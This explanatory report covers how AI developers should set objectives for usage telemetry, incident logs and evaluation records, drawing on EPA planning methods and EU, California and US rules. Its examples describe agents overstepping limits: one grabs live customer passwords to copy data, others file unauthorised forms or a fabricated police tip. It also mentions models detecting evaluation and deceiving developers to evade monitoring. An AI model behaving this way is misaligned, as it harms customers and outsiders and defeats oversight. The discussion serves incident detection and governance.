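# Setting Objectives for the Logs, Incident Reports and Evaluation Records of AI Developers

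## The records AI developers keep and the uses they are put to

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of how people use their models, what goes wrong, and how the models behave in tests. Software writes most of these records, and a large developer's staff could read only a small fraction of them. Developers use the same records to bill customers, show regulators that they met their obligations, notice when a model is doing something dangerous, work out afterwards why it did so, and learn how often such things happen.

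Those uses require different data, and the differences matter more now that developers sell agents. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that acts towards a goal with little supervision. Its record is a chain of actions rather than a chatbot's conversation, and any one of those actions may look harmless on its own. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, therefore recommends describing the whole trajectory that led to the bad outcome.

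In an invented example, a shipping company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in its invoicing software and tells it to stay in the test environment. The agent reads the code, opens a configuration file that happens to hold the password to the live customer database and, without being told to, issues a command to copy a few hundred customer rows so that the test has realistic data. The system refuses the command because the classifier, a small model that checks each command before it runs, times out. The agent makes up some customers instead, repairs the test and stops. The run takes 14 minutes and 63 tool calls, and costs $1.90.

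### Three kinds of record

*Usage telemetry* is what a deployed system records automatically while people or programs use it: prompts, outputs, tool calls, times, account identifiers. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the manual page on telemetry for the coding agent Claude Code, presents it to customers as a way to track usage, costs and tool activity. Anthropic sorts the data into counters (of sessions, cost, lines of code and tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes), structured records of each prompt, request, error and tool result, and traces that link the steps of an interaction. Cowork, another Anthropic agent, exports similar events. A simplified line that combines several of its fields, with invented values, might look like this for the refused command:

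`2026-11-03 14:07:22 organization.id=org_51 user.account_uuid=8f2c request_id=req_7731 tool=shell permission_mode=auto classifier_verdict=unavailable cost_usd=0.04`

In Anthropic's documentation, "unavailable" marks a check that could not run or finish, after which Cowork denies the call. This line shows that a classifier was down for a moment, but it does not mention the customer database. That information is in the *activity log*, the time-ordered record of what an agent received, produced and did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes all of an agent's inputs and outputs in that log, and recommends a log for each component of the system so that an investigator can tell which component contributed to the failure.

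An *incident log* is a developer's internal list of events in which its system caused harm or broke a limit, with what the staff found and did. An *incident report* is an account of one such event that goes outside the team that found it, to a regulator, an affected customer or the public. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, advises developers to set criteria and severity scores for near misses as well as incidents, so one list can sensibly hold both. An entry for the shipping company's run:

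`NM-118 | occurred 3 Nov, found 5 Nov | agent tried to copy live customer data, uninstructed | command refused on classifier timeout | no data left | fix: no live passwords in test setups`

The two days between the dates are the detection delay. In this story, an engineer at the shipping company noticed the refused command while reviewing the agent's work and wrote to the developer. Reports like hers are not unusual. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

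An *evaluation record* is what a developer keeps from a test or training run of a model: the task, the settings, the transcript, the score and the environment. Suppose the developer turns the near miss into a test, with a live-looking password planted in a configuration file, and runs it 200 times:

`task=password_in_config v3 | model build 4.2 | run 41 of 200 | tools: shell, editor | score: fail, queried live database at step 22 | environment image e-907 | transcript t-41`

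Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers also document the code and data behind evaluation results. Without them, an outsider cannot check a score. Evaluation records can overlap with the incident log, since agents can also break limits during a test, and the agencies' guidance deals mainly with incidents of that sort. The transcript of such a test can be both an evaluation record and evidence in an investigation.

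### Incident, near miss and denominator

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that did not cause an incident but foreseeably could have.

People in the field do not agree on what counts as an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues show that the OECD's definition requires harm that actually happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm". Statutes define narrower events, such as the EU AI Act's "serious incident". NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. In slides for a 2026 workshop, NIST separated attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction.

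The shipping company's run is a near miss under the agencies' wording because the refused command compromised nothing. If the classifier had answered in time and allowed the command, the run would have been a control incident. If an attacker had used the configuration file to plant the instruction to copy the data, it would not primarily be a control incident, because the agencies treat an agent that follows an adversary's instruction as instructed. The agent's command could be identical in all three cases. The last case differs in what the agent read, so a log that records actions but not inputs is not enough to determine which kind of event took place.

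An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by a measure of use, called the denominator. Suppose a developer logs 4 incidents in January, over 10,000 agent runs that average 15 minutes, and 12 in June, over 20,000 runs that average an hour. The count tripled, and the rate per thousand runs rose by half, from 0.4 to 0.6. But the runs totaled 2,500 agent-hours in January and 20,000 in June, so the rate per thousand agent-hours fell from 1.6 to 0.6. Which rate matters depends on whether the danger grows with the number of tasks or with the time agents spend running.

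Public collections of incidents have no such figure to divide by. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events that involved agents. Of the 336 in which a generative system itself acted, 81, or 24%, did real harm. That share describes the collection and, as the paper warns, should not be read as the chance of harm, because the catalogue mixes failures in ordinary use with researchers' demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone. Press attention skews such lists further. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, quotes a participant who complained that the incidents people monitor "are so dependent on news coverage".

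### What the records are for

Developers collect much of their telemetry mainly for commercial purposes. Billing requires the counters and account identifier from the invented run, but not its content. Product teams want to know which tools the agent called and how often they failed, and Anthropic lists success rates, average execution times and error patterns among the analyses that its exported events support. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, usage statistics, billing information and similar records, and its definition excludes what customers write. Model training is the commercial use that requires the content, and the obstacle is getting permission. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer opts in.

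Commercial telemetry can still be useful for safety, though it omits information that safety work needs. A session counter built for invoices, for example, is a good denominator for calculating rates. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops thought developers underused telemetry as a guide to usage patterns.

*Compliance* means showing that someone met a duty set by a statute, a contract or the company's own published policy. An auditor reviewing the shipping company's run would ask who started the agent, which permissions it had, whether its commands were checked before they ran, and what the system did when the check failed. Very little of the transcript is relevant to these questions, but gaps in the log matter, because an auditor cannot confirm that the check ran on a day the log is missing. OpenAI supplies records for this purpose through its Compliance Platform,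 which gives business and education customers logs and metadata from their ChatGPT workspaces to use in tools for legal discovery, data-loss prevention and security monitoring.

A record can meet a reporting requirement and still be poor at detecting problems. *AI Incident Collection*, a 2023 explainer by Frase and Dixon, gives an example from American banking. A 1970 law requires banks to file a rigidly structured report on any transaction above $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering one. A later amendment added the suspicious activity report, which has free text and categories that the Treasury updates as new patterns emerge. This report is harder to analyse but, in their judgement, much better for catching new kinds of crime.

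*Safety* staff use records to detect an event and then to investigate it, and the two tasks have conflicting requirements. Detection has to be fast. Sidhu and colleagues describe layers of automated checks in which fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of accumulated logs look for failures that both missed. In the invented run, the useful signal was a single command that named the live database, and the other 62 tool calls would mostly have been noise. A monitor would have had to receive that command within seconds to stop it, or within hours to warn the customer.

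Investigators need nearly every kind of record, but only for the few runs under suspicion. The agent may have turned to live data because the instruction was ambiguous about what "test environment" covered, because a comment in the code recommended real customer rows, or because an earlier step had failed and left it without data. To tell which, an investigator needs the instruction, the files as the agent saw them, the order of the tool calls, the permissions in force and the exact model version. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds the model's reasoning tokens, its memory, and how much autonomy the agent had in practice, which may differ from what its designers intended. Running the task again is a weak substitute for these records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports, from a workshop with more than 400 participants, that AI systems may give different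 outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

*Research* uses records to find out what is generally true, such as how often agents use passwords they come upon by accident. The shipping company's run alone is almost useless for this. A researcher needs the same few fields from thousands of runs, including those in which an agent saw a password and didn't use it, but usually doesn't need names. Evaluation records help because the developer controls the conditions. If 7 of the 200 test runs end in a query to the live database, the rate is 3.5% under those conditions. That rate may not hold in customers' offices; Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Telemetry covers real use but is incomplete. For instance, Cowork sends the permission and classifier fields, which a safety researcher would want, only from newer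 versions of the desktop application, so comparisons that include older versions lack them.

The periods and speeds below are rough, and a given law or contract may override them.

| Use | Who asks | Question | How soon | How complete | How long to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and product | Finance and product teams | What did customers use, and what failed? | Days to a month | Every charge, little content | Until the accounts close |
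| Model training | Training team | Would this example improve the model? | Months | A selection, full content, with permission | As long as the permission covers |
| Compliance | Auditors, regulators, customers' lawyers | Did the company meet its duty? | By the legal or audit deadline | No gaps, few fields | As long as the duty requires |
| Safety: detection | Safety and security staff | Is something dangerous happening? | Seconds to days | Every run, only the telling fields | Days to weeks |
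| Safety: investigation | Incident team, outside investigators | What happened, and why? | Days to months | Everything, for a few runs | Until the inquiry closes |
| Research | Researchers inside and outside | How often, and under what conditions? | Months to years | A comparable sample, dull runs included | Years, without identities |

Investigation is hard to plan for because it requires the full content of a few runs, and nobody knows which ones at the time of recording. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore suggests that developers store complete activity logs for a default initial period and extend it when a case needs more work. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires it or protection from harm makes it reasonably necessary. Under a 30-day rule, an engineer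 who reviewed the agent's work after two days would find the command still on file, but after five weeks she might find only a billing record.

### Who decides

At an AI developer, the engineers who write the logging code often decide by default which records are kept. The safety team wants quick access to content. Security staff want much the same, but with tight access controls, because a store of prompts and passwords is worth stealing. Privacy staff would rather keep less and delete it sooner. Lawyers may agree with them until a dispute seems likely, then forbid any deletion. Researchers care most that field names stay the same.

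Outsiders also influence what developers record and keep. Regulators can set minimum contents and deadlines, and customers can withhold data. OpenAI, for example, lets approved customers keep most of their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Outside evaluators may need transcripts and settings, while investigators arrive last and can use only the records that survive. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance contains a request, but no requirement, for developers to share information on control incidents and near misses with two of the agencies.

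Sidhu and colleagues observe that regulations and standards typically make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system mainly responsible for monitoring it, although none of these can see every sign of harm. When they compared the published safety frameworks of 11 developers, about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents, and only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing outputs after they had left the developer's control. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that published frameworks may understate what companies do internally. They also list the purpose of incident reports as an open problem: whether the reports should give enough detail to work out causes, or only enough to identify events that deserve a closer look. Frase and Dixon argue that collectors should settle the purpose first, because it should guide who collects what data, when and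 how.

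## Writing an objective before choosing what to record

An objective is a written statement of the decision that a record must inform, for whom, how soon and with what tolerable error. A developer that writes one first can derive the fields of a log from it. Without one, the staff find out only during an incident whether the log holds the right fields. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the decision, and the person who makes it.
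2. State the question whose answer would change what that person does.
3. Define the event to look for, and the population of runs to look in.
4. Set the tolerable miss rate (the share of real events that nobody notices), the tolerable false-alarm rate and the tolerable delay.
5. Derive the fields. A field belongs in the log if someone needs it to recognise the event or to act on it.
6. Set the retention period, and decide who may read the record.
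7. Name an owner, who keeps the record in working order, and a date for reviewing the objective.

Little of this is new. Environmental regulators and software engineers worked out the main ideas long ago, for soil samples and programming defects.

### Data Quality Objectives

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires systematic planning before anyone collects data for a project that it funds or regulates. *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (EPA, 2006) explains the agency's recommended method, using a waste incinerator in the Midwest as an example. The plant had started accepting waste that might include appliances and batteries, and the company worried that the plant's ash now contained too much cadmium, a toxic metal, to go in the municipal landfill.

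The planning team first states the problem, who is on the team and its budget (here, under $2,500 for sampling). Second, it writes down the question and the actions that could follow from the answer, which here means asking whether a container of ash must go to a costly hazardous-waste landfill or can go to the municipal one. Third, it lists the information it needs, in this case the cadmium that leaches out of the ash in a standard laboratory test. Fourth, it defines the population as all the ash in one container. Fifth, it writes an "if, then, else" rule as though it will know the true mean concentration. If the mean is 1.0 milligram per litre or more, the container goes to the hazardous-waste landfill; otherwise, it goes to the municipal one. Sixth, because the team will not know the true mean exactly, it sets limits on the chance of deciding wrongly. Seventh, it looks for the cheapest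 sampling plan that meets those limits. If it can't afford any, it reconsiders which errors it can accept.

The sixth step is the most useful to a developer of AI systems. The team chooses a baseline condition, which it assumes is true unless the data show otherwise. It can then make two errors: rejecting a true baseline (a false rejection) or accepting a false one (a false acceptance). EPA advises choosing the baseline by asking which error would do more harm, and gives the example of a suspect site that is treated as hazardous until the data show that it isn't. It suggests a 1% limit on each error as a starting point, and a team that wants a looser limit has to write down why. The agency's soil screening guidance starts from 5% and 20% instead. EPA warns against adopting such numbers without considering the consequences of each error.

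A "gray region" runs from the threshold to the level at which a false acceptance becomes serious. The team accepts a high error rate inside it, because telling 1.0 from 1.05 takes many samples and hardly matters.

Some studies produce an estimate rather than a choice between actions. In EPA's example, a city wants to know the average density of bacteria at a river beach each day of the swimming season. For estimates, the team sets an acceptable width of uncertainty instead of the two error limits.

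### Goal-Question-Metric

*The Goal Question Metric Approach*, by Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, describes a method (GQM) originally developed to evaluate defects in software projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The team first sets a goal, which has a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. They then break the goal into questions and choose the metrics that would answer each question.

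In their example, the purpose is to improve, the issue is timeliness, the object is the processing of change requests, and the viewpoint is the project manager's. One question is how fast the process runs now, which the team answers with the average time per request, the standard deviation and the share of requests that exceed an upper limit. Another is whether staff follow the documented process, which the team answers with the project manager's own rating and the share of exceptions found in reviews.

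Basili and colleagues argue that starting from the available data fails because software has many observable characteristics, and without a goal it is unclear which to use or how to interpret them. They take the goal's purpose and issue from the organisation's policy and strategy, the object from a description of its processes, and the viewpoint from its structure. But Basili, Heidrich and colleagues (2014) later acknowledged that GQM doesn't address how to link measurement to the organisation's strategy. An AI developer will have the same problem if its safety policy promises only "responsible deployment".

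### What carries over to AI records

AI developers can use the "if, then, else" rule almost unchanged, and they too can write it before collecting anything. The two kinds of error become misses and false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers document how many of each they will tolerate and set targets for the time to detection. Comparing the consequences of each kind of error, as EPA does, is one way to choose the numbers. The advice about money also applies. Frase and Dixon say that people collecting incidents may have to choose a less demanding goal if resources fall short.

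GQM adds the viewpoint from which something is measured, which EPA handles by putting the decision makers on the planning team. The viewpoint matters because a product manager sees a refused command as a nuisance, while a safety engineer sees it as a warning. GQM also allows for judgement. Its inventors use objective measures for mature processes and more subjective measures for unstable ones, which include agents. But GQM, as they describe it, has no step for setting limits on error or delay, so a developer who used it alone would have a sensible list of fields but wouldn't know how reliable the record had to be or how soon it was needed.

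Several of EPA's assumptions fail for AI records. The incinerator's container sits untouched until the laboratory reports its results, within five working days, so a chemist who forgot to test for lead could take another sample. An agent's run is over in minutes. If nobody recorded the page the agent was reading, the page may have changed by the next day, and a repeat run may go differently.

EPA also says that sampling error is generally much larger than measurement error, so more of the budget should go to reducing it. For AI logs, measurement error is probably the larger of the two. Software can record every run, which removes most of the sampling error at that stage, but there is no standard laboratory test for "without authority". A person or a model has to read the instruction and judge, and two readers may disagree. When a developer judges many runs, a limit on false alarms per day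 is easier to plan around than a percentage. For 20,000 harmless runs a month, a 1% limit allows 200 false alarms.

EPA's rules usually rely on averages, which are of little use to someone looking for a single serious event. The population a developer samples can also change, unlike ash in a closed container. A new model version can behave differently from the last one, which is why Sidhu and colleagues want thresholds recalibrated at regular intervals and after model updates. Ash also raises no privacy concerns, so EPA's seven steps don't include deleting samples or restricting who may look at them, and a developer has to add both.

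### One form, three objectives

Suppose a developer sells an agent that browses the web for customers. The agent makes 100,000 runs a month, and in 20,000 of them it submits at least one form on someone else's website. In one run, a shipping company asks what a port requires for refrigerated cargo. The agent can't find the answer, so it submits the port's inspection request form in the company's name. Two days later, an inspector calls to arrange a visit.

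In 2026, TechRadar published *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. It lists US State Department forms among the outside systems that developers' agents reached during training or evaluation. It also says that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that the tip went undetected for 72 days.

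The hard part of the definition is "without authority". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that permission to use a tool doesn't authorise every use of it: a purchasing agent may have leave to compare offers but none to place an order. US guidance of October 2026 helps a little. According to The Vanguard USA, it asks operators to define the intended scope of actions for each agent, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that its examples of control incidents include unauthorised communications with outside parties. The developer might settle on this:

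> An agent submits a form on a website outside the customer's systems, the website accepts it, and no user instruction, customer setting or approval during the run covers the submission.

Search boxes, log-ins and cookie notices don't count. If a control blocks the submission, the event is a near miss. If the agent sends the same form forty times in one run, the staff log one event. The sheet has to state this rule because Sidhu and colleagues list the counting of repeats among the field's open problems. It also needs a rule for when the agent sends a form by following instructions on a hostile web page. The US agencies don't class that primarily as a control incident, but the inspector phones either way, so the developer counts it and records the cause.

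The detection objective could then read:

> If an agent has submitted a form without authority to a public body, bank, hospital or emergency service, the on-call safety engineer suspends form submission on that account and warns the site. Otherwise, the agent carries on. This objective covers all customers' runs and allows at most 5% misses, 20 false alarms a day and a 15-minute delay.

Newsletter sign-ups and requests for brochures fall into the gray region, and the engineer accepts missing all of them. For the sensitive sites, a miss does more harm than a false alarm, so the developer adopts the suspicious baseline and treats a submission as unauthorised until the record shows otherwise. The log therefore needs fields for the evidence that a submission was authorised, namely the instruction, the permission settings and any approval. An alarm goes off if that evidence is missing.

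The staff can't measure the miss rate from live traffic alone, because they have no list of the events that went unnoticed. So each month they stage 200 unauthorised submissions on dummy websites and count how many the monitor misses. More than 10 misses in a month exceeds the limit.

The compliance objective starts where detection ends:

> The head of compliance decides whether the company owes anyone a notice. If a confirmed unauthorised submission went to a public body or contained personal data, the company notifies the customer and the website within 48 hours of confirming it, as it promised in its contracts. Otherwise, the event goes into a quarterly summary. This rule applies to all confirmed events, about ten a month. At most 1 in 100 notices may be late or missing, and at most 1 in 5 may be needless.

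A needless notice leads only to an extra letter and some embarrassment, so the limit on such notices is loose. The objective's weakness is that it counts time only from confirmation. A record of this kind would have shown no problem during the 72 days when nobody knew about the Philadelphia tip. The developer can fix this only through the detection objective, or by adding the date of the event to the compliance record so that an auditor can see the delay before confirmation.

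For research, the developer needs an estimate, with a decision at the end of it:

> The head of training decides in April whether to build training tasks around vague instructions. The decision requires an estimate of the share of the current model's form-submitting runs from January to March that include an unauthorised submission. The team needs separate estimates for instructions that mention forms and instructions that don't, each to within half a percentage point. If the share is at least one percentage point higher where the instructions don't mention forms, the team builds the tasks. Otherwise, it looks for another cause.

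If the share is near 2%, this takes about 3,000 runs in each group. (Eurasia Review reports a much higher figure from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. Its researchers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.) A model can label the 6,000 runs, but its mistakes matter a lot at such low rates. If its false positive rate is 1%, a true share of 2% is measured as nearly 3%. People therefore read all of the roughly 180 runs that the model flags, and a small random sample of the rest.

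The three objectives lead to these records:

| | Compliance | Detection | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Case number; dates of event, discovery and confirmation; customer; website; kinds of personal data sent; cause; notices sent, with signatory | Time; run and account identifiers; instruction; permission settings; approvals; website; form labels and contents; last page the agent read | Model version; type of instruction; type of website; number of steps before the form; authorised or not, and who judged |
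| Sampling rule | Every confirmed event | Every submission to a sensitive site; people read only the alarms | 3,000 random runs from each group, harmless ones included |
| Reading speed | Within 48 hours of confirmation, then a quarterly audit | Software in seconds, an engineer within 15 minutes | Once, in the weeks after the quarter ends |
| Retention | Five years | 14 days, or until a case closes | Five years, without identities |
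| Access | Compliance staff and auditors | On-call safety staff | Research staff |
| Owner | Compliance manager | Head of monitoring | Lead researcher |
| Review | Yearly, and when contracts change | Quarterly, and at each model release | When the April decision falls due |

The website is almost the only field the three records share, and the research record stores only its type. The records can still draw on the same stream of data. Basili and colleagues note that several goals can share a metric, and they advise using existing data where it is reliable. But a record designed for one purpose is a poor substitute for a record designed for another. The compliance file leaves out harmless runs, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. The detection log covers only sensitive websites, such as those of banks and hospitals, so a researcher who sampled from it would overestimate how often agents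 write to them.

### The case for recording everything first

One argument for recording everything now and giving it a purpose later is that people write objectives about failures they have seen or can imagine, and agents keep failing in other ways. A developer in 2024 would probably not have put "the agent sends a false tip to the police" on an objective sheet.

There are good reasons for this, since data that was never recorded can't be recovered later. Participants in the NIST workshop that ExecutiveGov describes wanted telemetry from the model's reasoning. Conventional security monitoring may not capture this, so a conventional list of what to record would probably have left it out. NIST is still at an early stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute plans to examine how logging should change for AI, which could lead it to update its log-management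 guidance. Sidhu and colleagues favour stated purposes but concede that developers may not know which metrics will later prove important for judging how severe a harm was. Criminals also learned to avoid triggering American banks' fixed report on large transactions, which suggests that it is risky to decide too early what matters.

However, the bank example only supports leaving room for surprises within an objective, not doing without one. The suspicious activity report that did better has open fields, but it also has a clear purpose, and a bank files it about conduct that someone already finds suspicious.

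A plan to record "everything" can also leave things out. A TechRadar article complains that the October guidance names four layers to monitor (the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network) but omits identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. A developer that recorded everything at those four layers would still miss the identity layer, and would probably discover the gap during an investigation. Because someone always has to choose what to record, it is better to put that choice in writing.

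The larger problem is that a record is of no use until someone reads it. A complete log of the Philadelphia run would not have shortened the 72 days by itself. Basili and colleagues' argument against working upwards from data shows that a large set of fields is hard to interpret without a goal, but it doesn't settle whether to keep them. The reasons not to keep them indefinitely are cost and the risk of theft, since each month of retention adds to the data that could be stolen.

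A developer can meet most of the objection by keeping a full record for a short time and declaring an exploratory objective for it. With illustrative figures again:

> The company keeps full logs of every run for 30 days, and only two analysts and the incident investigators can open them. Each week the analysts read 100 randomly chosen runs and look for agent behaviour that no current objective covers. Each month the head of safety decides whether to write a new objective. If the analysts have found behaviour that could hurt someone outside the company, the head of safety writes one with its own fields. Otherwise, the logs expire on schedule.

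EPA allows this. It accepts purely descriptive questions, such as which invertebrates and plants live along a watershed. It also expects early rounds of a study to be preliminary and inexpensive, with more effort as the consequences of a wrong conclusion become more serious. The analysts can also start with the fields already on file and ask whether they can use them to answer a question that nobody posed. If so, that question can become the next objective.

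Part of the objection still holds. At 100 runs a week, behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs will turn up about once in two years. The 30 days are also a guess. They would have run out long before anyone noticed the Philadelphia tip, and we know only in hindsight that 90 days would have been enough. TechRadar says that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May 2026. Nobody knows how long an unforeseen failure will take to detect, so nobody can calculate how long to keep the full record. A small random sample, kept for years with identities removed, would let researchers look back for the start of a trend, but it would rarely contain the specific run an investigator wants.

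So the objection is right that a developer has to log more than its current objectives call for. It is much less convincing as a reason to keep the surplus for years, or to expect anyone to find things in it without a question in mind.

### Signs of a bad objective

Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards* attributes the failure of many software metrics programmes to poorly defined or missing objectives. AI developers can check for the same problem before they build anything.

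One test is to ask what the reader of a number would do if the number doubled. For example, a safety dashboard might show the average length of agent runs. If the head of safety would do nothing differently when the average rose from 15 minutes to 30, no decision depends on the chart. The average may still be worth having as a denominator or for billing, but then it belongs under those objectives and their retention periods. Another quick check is to try writing the "else" half of the rule, because people who can't say what they would do otherwise usually haven't identified a decision.

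An objective without an owner can fail for months before anyone notices. For example, the alarms may go to the shared mailbox of a team that has since dissolved, so when the model changes and a field goes blank, nobody sees the alarm and the dashboard stays green. Sidhu and colleagues suggest a rule for what happens, such as an external audit, when detection takes longer than its target. Somebody has to notice the overrun to invoke the rule, so the sheet should name a person to watch for overruns, and a deputy.

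An objective that consists only of the words "monitor safety" has a purpose and arguably an issue, but it lacks the other two of GQM's four parts, an object (which agents, doing what?) and a viewpoint. Because it defines no event, nobody can show that the monitoring missed one. The exploratory objective above is nearly as open about what the analysts might find, but it specifies who reads, how much they read, and what the head of safety does with the result.

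"Zero missed incidents" has a similar defect, though it sounds much stricter. EPA tells its planners that they can never eliminate the chance of a wrong decision. A developer that writes zero hasn't said how many misses it would accept or what it would give up to prevent more, so the engineers who set the alarm threshold will end up deciding that for it.

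## What law and official guidance require developers to record and report

Legislators in the EU, California and New York have already set some of the objectives that a developer's records must meet. Some of their rules state a purpose, which makes it fairly clear which fields to record. Others specify only what triggers a report and when it is due, so the developer has to work out what the recipient will do with the report and what data that requires.

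### Logs for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act sets many of its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. Most are either used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or part of a product that Annex I covers, such as a medical device. A *provider* develops such a system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses it.

Article 12, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events that help people identify situations in which it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may change substantially. It must also be able to record events that help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in operation.

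This is close to an objective, although it sets no limits on error or delay. Suppose a provider sells a system that ranks job applicants, and a hospital uses it to hire nurses. Noticing a substantial change requires the model version and settings behind each ranking. Monitoring the system after sale requires comparable fields from all the provider's customers, including what recruiters did with the rankings. The hospital needs to see errors while the hiring round is still open, because a report three months later can't help a nurse whom the system wrongly ranked last. Article 12 names none of these fields, so the provider has to derive them.

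The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database from a distance. *Article 12 Record Keeping*, a page that reproduces the provision, lists four items: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the results. An auditor can therefore see who checked a match. But the minimum leaves out inputs that produced no match, so the auditor can't look for people whom the system failed to recognise. It also leaves out what the verifiers decided, so the auditor can't calculate the share of false matches. A log with only these four items would help assign responsibility but would be poor for measuring performance, which the article's general purposes arguably also require.

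Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The purpose may require longer than six months. If rejected applicants had a year to bring a discrimination claim, the hospital could hardly argue that six months was appropriate. The duty covers only logs that the provider or deployer controls. If the ranking system sends each application to another company's general-purpose model, that company may delete its copy after 30 days, so the provider can't rely on that copy for the other five months.

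These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rule applies from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council set these dates in an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its recitals explain that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

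### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider uses the data to decide whether the system still complies with the Act. To do this, the provider needs to know how often the system fails, so it has to collect data on ordinary runs as well as failures.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the provider has 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died, or two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. These periods start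 when the provider becomes aware of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes.

Those rules imply that developers need to record three things that telemetry rarely includes: the kind of harm, which determines the deadline; the country, which determines who receives the report; and the date an employee first knew of the event, which determines whether the report is late. A developer that records only the time of the event can't show that it met its reporting duty.

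Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, so in practice they will matter little until the postponed rules take effect. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already have duties under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, document their adversarial tests, and track serious incidents. They must report relevant information about incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

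The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns that phrase into specific deadlines. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The Code's commitment on serious incidents requires a signatory to file a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains open, file a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

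The Code also lists what a report should contain, as far as the signatory knows it:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events, and the model involved;
- the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do;
- an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguard that failed;
- related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

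A near miss doesn't trigger a report under the Code, but a company that hasn't logged its near misses won't be able to complete the last item when it reports a serious incident. The item on root causes also requires inputs and outputs from before the incident.

In September 2025, the Commission published a draft reporting template for Article 73, along with draft guidance, and in November it published a template for general-purpose models. Before a developer has anything to report, it can try filling in the templates for an old incident to see which fields its logs would let it complete.

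### California, New York and the federal government

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required *frontier developers* (companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations) to report "critical safety incidents". The four kinds include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage; and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

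The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrably and materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

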